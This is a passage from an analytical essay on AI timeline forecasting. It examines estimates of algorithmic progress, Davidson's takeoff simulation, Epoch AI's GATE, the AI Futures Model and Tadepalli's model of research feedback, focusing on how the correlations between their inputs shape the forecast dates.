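Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. After each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. This supports the model's first equation but does not test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, the assumption that makes the effect of a slowdown so large.

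Some researchers at AI companies describe compute as a bottleneck. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues write that limits on compute would make it harder to discover and benefit from methods that help only in large runs.

Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which researchers' labor contributes to progress:

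growth rate of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of labor],

where α is the weight on labor. Suppose that λ/β is 1, α is 0.5, and compute and labor both grow by 0.5 OOM a year. If compute growth halves while labor keeps growing, algorithmic progress falls from 0.5 to 0.375 OOM a year, instead of to 0.25. If the slowdown in spending affects hiring as much as computing, the result is the same as in the simpler model.

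This dependence links algorithmic progress to physical compute, not to the requirement. Fast algorithmic progress tends to come with fast growth in physical compute, so total growth is more uncertain. In the earlier example, where the two were independent, total growth had a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM a year. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 0.35.

A slowdown in progress can also create a negative correlation between the requirement and the average rate of algorithmic progress, because a higher requirement takes longer to meet and more of the wait falls after the slowdown. Suppose that physical compute and algorithms each add 0.5 OOM a year for six years and 0.2 OOM a year after that. A gap of 4 OOM closes in four years, with algorithms improving by 0.5 OOM a year throughout. A gap of 10 OOM takes 16 years, and algorithms improve by only 0.31 OOM a year on average, even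 though the requirement has no influence on research in this example. A simulation that draws one constant rate of progress for the whole period would not capture this correlation.

### Current measurements of the rate

The rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain that its correlation with anything else is hard to measure. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60 times a year. The top of that range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least training compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach each level of capability.

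| Source | What it measures | Times a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Progress implied by time horizons | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 | 0.78 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 1.0 |
| MIRI | Median across capability levels | 16 | 1.20 |
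| MIRI | Weighted average across capability levels | 60 | 1.76 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between about 3 and 4 times a year. Ho and colleagues got estimates from 1 to 50, depending on which family of Llama models they used to estimate k. Epoch AI gives its best guess an 80% range of 2 to 50 and says the numbers might change for trivial reasons. MIRI expects about 20 times for the coming year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

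If the lowest and highest rates in the table each continued for ten years, the total progress would differ by 14 OOM, slightly more than the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Nobody proposes that a rate of 60 times a year would last a decade, but the comparison shows that the rate deserves as much attention as the requirement.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability that some model has already reached. A later developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a model kept 97% of its predecessor's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The first developer to reach a new level has no model at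 that level to copy. A forecast of when advanced AI first becomes affordable should therefore use a lower rate of progress than the catch-up figures.

Companies with the most compute also tend to have better algorithms and data than others at the same time. The regressions behind several other estimates of algorithmic progress can confuse these influences if they assume equal algorithms everywhere, which bears directly on the correlation. Epoch AI reports Whitfill's argument that, after correcting for this, progress could be as much as nine times slower than one widely cited estimate of about 3 times a year.

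### Evidence that could settle the sign

In the most useful experiment, researchers would train the complete recipes of 2020, 2023 and 2026, including the data, at 10^18, 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would then compare how much compute the newer recipes save at each level of performance. Larger savings at higher levels would support a positive correlation, while equal savings at every level would remove the argument from scale. Epoch AI likewise calls for ablations at larger scale and for measurements of progress in post-training, the later phases that turn a text predictor into a useful system.

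Developers already have some of this information. The loss curves that Pachocki and Kaplan published in late 2026 cover models far larger than any in the academic experiments. Plotting the losses against training compute, as Raschka suggested for OpenAI's models, would help explain the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found. A few smaller runs with the same recipes would make the curves more informative.

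To test the common-cause argument, researchers would have to choose tasks before anyone knows which will be solved. For each task, they would estimate the compute that current methods need, then record how fast that amount falls over the following years. They would have to keep unsolved tasks in the sample. If the tasks that needed the most compute at the start improved most slowly, the correlation between the compute requirement and the speed of algorithmic progress would be negative.

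Until 2025, experimental compute and research labor both grew quickly at the leading companies, so the record fits either as the main cause of algorithmic progress. The role of compute is easiest to see when the two stop growing together, such as when a company keeps hiring researchers while its computing budget stalls, or when a team loses access to chips.

None of this would fully separate the difficulty of the task from the inefficiency of current algorithms for a system that nobody has trained. Epoch AI's interactive model draws the compute requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress independently. To represent the disagreement, a forecaster could correlate the two positively in some runs and negatively in others, which would show how much the forecast depends on the sign of the correlation.

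## Simulations in which algorithmic progress responds to investment and automation

Forecasters can simulate the research that improves algorithms, including the part that AI does, instead of guessing how the compute requirement correlates with algorithmic progress. Spending and automation then determine how fast algorithms improve, and the simulation generates a correlation between the requirement and the rate of progress.

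### How feedback creates a correlation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy describes the best-known simulation of this kind. In it, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. A larger compute requirement takes longer to meet, which gives researchers more time to improve algorithms. Partly capable AI also speeds up the research, so progress gets faster as developers approach the requirement.

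How much this speedup matters depends on how early AI becomes useful. Davidson measures this with the "effective FLOP gap", the difference in effective compute between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them.

Suppose effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year while people do all the research. Once AI can perform 20% of tasks, it grows 2.5 times as fast on average, which is roughly the speedup in Davidson's simulations. If the requirement is 10 OOM away and the FLOP gap is 4 OOM, developers cover the first 6 OOM in 12 years and the last 4 in 3.2 years.

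| Distance to the requirement | Wait without automation | Wait with a FLOP gap of 4 OOM | Wait with FLOP gaps of 2, 4 and 6 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOM | 12 years | 7.2 years | 9.6 years |
| 10 OOM | 20 years | 15.2 years | 15.2 years |
| 14 OOM | 28 years | 23.2 years | 20.8 years |

With the same FLOP gap in every case, automation brings each date forward by 4.8 years, so the waits still differ by 16 years. But average growth is now 0.83 OOM a year for the lowest requirement and 0.60 for the highest, because the fast growth at the end covers a larger share of the distance when the requirement is low. The feedback therefore creates a negative correlation between the requirement and average growth.

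If higher requirements come with wider FLOP gaps, the correlation becomes slightly positive. Average growth is then 0.63 OOM a year in the lowest case and 0.67 in the highest, and the waits differ by only 11.2 years. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on how much useful work AI can do before it can do everything.

Davidson's best-guess scenarios show the same narrowing. For requirements of about 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP, with FLOP gaps of 3, 4 and 6 OOM, his model gives full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050. Cotra's method gives 2043, 2050 and 2062. For the highest requirement, the report lists the difference between the two methods as 8 years, but the dates are 12 years apart, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Either way, the range of Davidson's dates is three to seven years narrower than with Cotra's method.

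### Davidson's loop

Davidson's model repeats the following steps for each short period of simulated time:

1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending on the largest training run to get its effective compute.
2. Find the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with that much effective compute can perform. In the best-guess scenario, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 FLOP for all of them.
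3. Give those tasks to AI in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, and move people to the remaining tasks.
4. Calculate how much research gets done and how far it improves algorithms and chips.
5. Update GDP and spending, and repeat.

Automation has its largest effect late in this process. When AI performs half of all tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the others, so output at least doubles. Since developers can run many copies of an AI, output could rise as much as eightfold before the remaining human tasks limit it. The range is 1.2 to 2 times at 20% automation and 4 to 60 times at 75%.

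Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap. Without automation, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 OOM a year at first and 0.4 OOM a year after the share reaches its cap. If the requirement is low, a larger fraction of the necessary growth happens at the faster rate, which is another source of negative correlation.

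The evidence for the size of the FLOP gap is weak. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOM, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOM. Comparing brain size with ability in humans and other animals suggests about 2 OOM. If AI could perform the easier tasks after training with a short horizon but needed a long horizon for the rest, the gap would be more than 5 OOM.

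An outside reviewer objects in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that much of this evidence compares skill levels within one field. The FLOP gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI, which often belong to different fields. The reviewer would give more weight to comparisons between fields and treat many of the estimates as lower bounds instead of averaging them.

The same reviewer disputes the multiplication in step 1. In one set of experiments, the compute advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. If that trend held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the advantage would grow by a factor of about 150. Three such advances would add more than 6 OOM that a simple product leaves out, and the effect would be largest when requirements are high. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also support this argument for a positive correlation, but it again applies only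 if the advantages of future methods also grow with scale.

The training requirement can itself depend on the supply of compute. Davidson calculates that by the time a developer can afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, there will be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. A developer could instead train a smaller model and let it think for longer, which might lower the training requirement by 1 to 3 OOM or more. Allowing for this brings full automation about five years closer in his best-guess scenario.

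### Correlated inputs and the resulting dates

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the results of 10,000 simulations with random inputs. Davidson took the distribution for the compute requirement from Cotra, raised it by one order of magnitude because automating every cognitive task is harder than having a transformative effect, and cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The median requirement is about 10^36 FLOP.

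For every other input, he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws are log-uniform between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, so none can fall outside the outer values. The instructions for the code Epoch AI published instead treat the outer values as 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside them.

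Davidson did not draw the inputs independently. He describes three correlations as the most important:

| Inputs | Strength | Reason | Likely effect on the range of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | Money that flows into one area probably flows into others | Wider |
| Requirement and FLOP gap | Medium | If full automation needs very costly training, easier tasks may need much less | Narrower |
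| Requirement and growth of investment | Medium | With a low requirement, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster | Wider |

The last column follows from the earlier calculations. Davidson's report doesn't give results without the correlations, so their actual effect on the dates is unknown. He thinks he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the tails, though the limits on each input have the opposite effect.

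If the inputs imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the simulation rejects them and redraws everything except the requirement. Davidson does not redraw the requirement because Cotra had already adjusted its distribution to reflect that nobody had trained such a system. Rejecting these draws keeps wide FLOP gaps out of the trials with low requirements, and the narrower gaps shorten the median time from 20% to 100% automation by about a year.

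| Percentile | Year of full automation, median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Year of full automation, median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

These dates are for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, with enough copies to replace the people who do them. The dates for the first AGI, which requires only one copy, are almost the same: 2029 at the 10th percentile, 2043 at the median, 2071 at the 80th and 2100 or later at the 90th.

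The more aggressive distribution has a median requirement five orders of magnitude lower. It makes the 10th percentile date less than three years earlier, the median almost ten years earlier and the 80th percentile 26 years earlier. Late dates move most because they come from trials with high requirements, in which growth has time to slow as spending and research approach their limits.

The median in the main simulation is ten years earlier than Cotra's. In the best-guess scenario, Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending. The distribution still has a late tail, because feedback has little effect in trials where AI never becomes capable enough to do the research. A separate *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045, so the results vary by a couple of years between versions.

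### When a harder final step makes the early steps easier

A forecaster using Davidson's model sets the requirement for all tasks and the FLOP gap. In the code, Davidson's formula for the easier tasks then places each other level of automation below that requirement by a fixed multiple of the gap. For the 5% level, the multiple is 1.36.

Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as expected, but learns nothing new about the tasks AI can do at the 20% level. The requirement for the hardest tasks rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, so the gap between the two levels must widen from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude to keep the 20% level at 10^32 FLOP.

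| Share of tasks AI can perform | Before the change (FLOP) | After the change (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Reaching the 5% level now takes a tenth as much compute, even though the forecaster has learned only about the hardest tasks. Investors then start spending more about two and a half years earlier, and the additional money brings the 20% level forward too.

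Linking the levels this way is a sensible default for someone with no specific information about either range, because if tasks vary greatly in difficulty above the 20% level, they probably also do below it. But it is wrong for someone whose evidence concerns only the hardest tasks. With fixed distances below the 20% level, the early dates do not change, and the time from 20% to 100% automation becomes 11 years instead of 8.6.

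A related problem affects one of Davidson's headline results, that for a fixed requirement, a slower transition from 20% to 100% automation makes full automation arrive earlier. This is correct when only the FLOP gap changes. In the example with a requirement 10 OOM away, widening the gap from 4 to 7 OOM shortens the wait for full automation from 15.2 to 11.6 years.

However, whatever makes the gap wide may also make partial automation less useful. AI might handle the easy tasks while people still struggle to keep up with the others. If AI then speeds up research only 1.25 times instead of 2.5 times, the wait with the wider gap is 17.2 years, longer than before the change. Varying one input at a time therefore implicitly assumes that the inputs are independent, even in a model that simulates feedback in detail.

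### Investment as a decision in GATE

Davidson chose the growth rates of investment before and after the wake-up himself, and he calls these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment within the model. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. In the growth model, investment responds to economic conditions, and raising it quickly is costly. Beliefs about the compute requirement can then influence spending, because investors have more reason to pay for compute when they expect useful automation sooner.

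*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings and still takes its compute requirement from the method of biological anchors. GATE therefore changes how supply responds to the requirement more than it changes the evidence for it. In an outside review, *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt credits GATE with a better account of how automation earns money that companies then invest in chip factories.

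One of GATE's inputs shows how much a model of feedback can depend on a single economic guess. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI performs a share x of tasks and is available in unlimited amounts, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − x)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Davidson's best guess corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, so automating half of all tasks could raise output up to eightfold. The limit is about sixfold with GATE's main value of 0.61 and almost 60-fold at the top of GATE's range, 0.83. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, σ is zero and output can only double. Economists have estimated how well machines replace workers in general, but those estimates are a loose guide to how well AI can replace researchers.

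### Replacing the brain with trends in AI performance

The original version of the AI Futures Model, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The group guesses how long the tasks must be for an Automated Coder, the AI that could replace an AI project's whole coding staff. Effective compute is still the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, but the distance to the requirement, in OOM, is now a product too:

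distance to the requirement = number of doublings still needed × OOM of effective compute per doubling.

The number of doublings in task length and the orders of magnitude (OOM) each doubling takes are both uncertain, and an error in either changes the exponent of the requirement, as in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Suppose that AI can complete 10-hour tasks and needs to reach 10,000-hour tasks, which takes about 10 doublings. If each doubling takes 0.3 OOM, the requirement is 3 OOM away. If the first takes 0.3 OOM and each later one takes 10% fewer OOM than the one before, the requirement is less than 2 OOM away. If each later one takes 10% more, it is 4.8 OOM away.

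METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) singles out the AI Futures Model's assumption about how the difficulty of doublings changes. Changing only this input could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's model, and one parameter can evidently matter more than most of the others.

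In its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. This method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19.

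Current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, while a survey of Anthropic employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time and target, the wait would be about 44 months if current uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

This method also creates a strong positive correlation between the requirement and the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, 21 months of growth puts the requirement about 1.8 OOM away. If it grows by 2 OOM a year, the same trend in uplift puts the requirement 3.5 OOM away. The wait is 21 months in both cases because the forecaster started from a trend over time. Drawing the requirement and the growth rate independently would remove this correlation and produce waits of 11 to 42 months from the same evidence. The growth rate affects the date only if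 it later changes, for example because AI speeds up research or spending slows.

The group corrected an error of this kind. Its earlier code assumed that AI was not yet speeding up growth in effective compute. The code therefore overestimated the improvement from each OOM and underestimated how many more OOMs were required. The simulation then covered those OOMs at the actual growth rate, which includes help from AI, so it reached the requirement too early. If AI had already increased growth by 20%, the code would have shortened the 21-month wait to about 18 months.

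Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results as a mixture, as Cotra did with her anchors. The methods produced similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement is limited evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced those choices.

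In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. His model's 90th percentile was 2062, but he chose a later date mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount.

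The second update made the dates slightly earlier again. With a third forecaster's inputs, the model gives a 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That forecaster considers this too confident and uses 60% and 80% instead. These latest forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays from regulation. They are also for an earlier milestone than Davidson's full automation, which partly explains why they put less probability on late dates than he does.

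### Choosing distributions for a model of research feedback

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether automated research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. He separates efficiency, the research that a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Greater efficiency acts like a larger population of automated researchers, but the tasks only people can do eventually limit their progress. Greater capability lets AI take over those tasks, but spreads the same compute over more work.

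Progress accelerates only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Lognormal |
| g_R, growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| g_h, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Lognormal |
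| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

The growth rates are natural logarithms per year, so the baseline means that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. These ranges are much narrower than those for a compute requirement, but a small difference can change whether a ratio exceeds 1.

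At the baseline, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. In 200,000 simulated draws, the median for capability returns is 2.01. Most of the difference comes from the choice of distributions. The distribution for σ is uniform from 0 to 0.83, so its midpoint is about 0.42, well below the baseline of 0.61. The middle of the distribution for k is also below its baseline. Both choices lower the capability returns without new evidence about them.

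Tadepalli draws all six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data. The two ratios are still correlated because both have the growth of research staff in the denominator, but the correlation between their logarithms is only about 0.1, based on the ranges in the table. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%, so if the ratios were independent, both would exceed 1 in about 48% of draws, compared with 49% in the simulation.

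A link between research staff and efficiency could matter more. If more researchers produce faster progress, which is an assumption of the model, a forecaster who underestimated the growth in staff should probably raise the estimate for efficiency too. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two quantities would narrow the 95% range for efficiency returns from 0.45–2.52 to about 0.54–2.12. The quantities can be related even when their data sources are independent, although independent sources make a shared measurement error less likely.

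Tadepalli cautions that 49% is a share of draws from distributions chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The ranking of the inputs is more useful, and growth in efficiency matters most. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether progress accelerates, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, so removing it would require knowing both. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.
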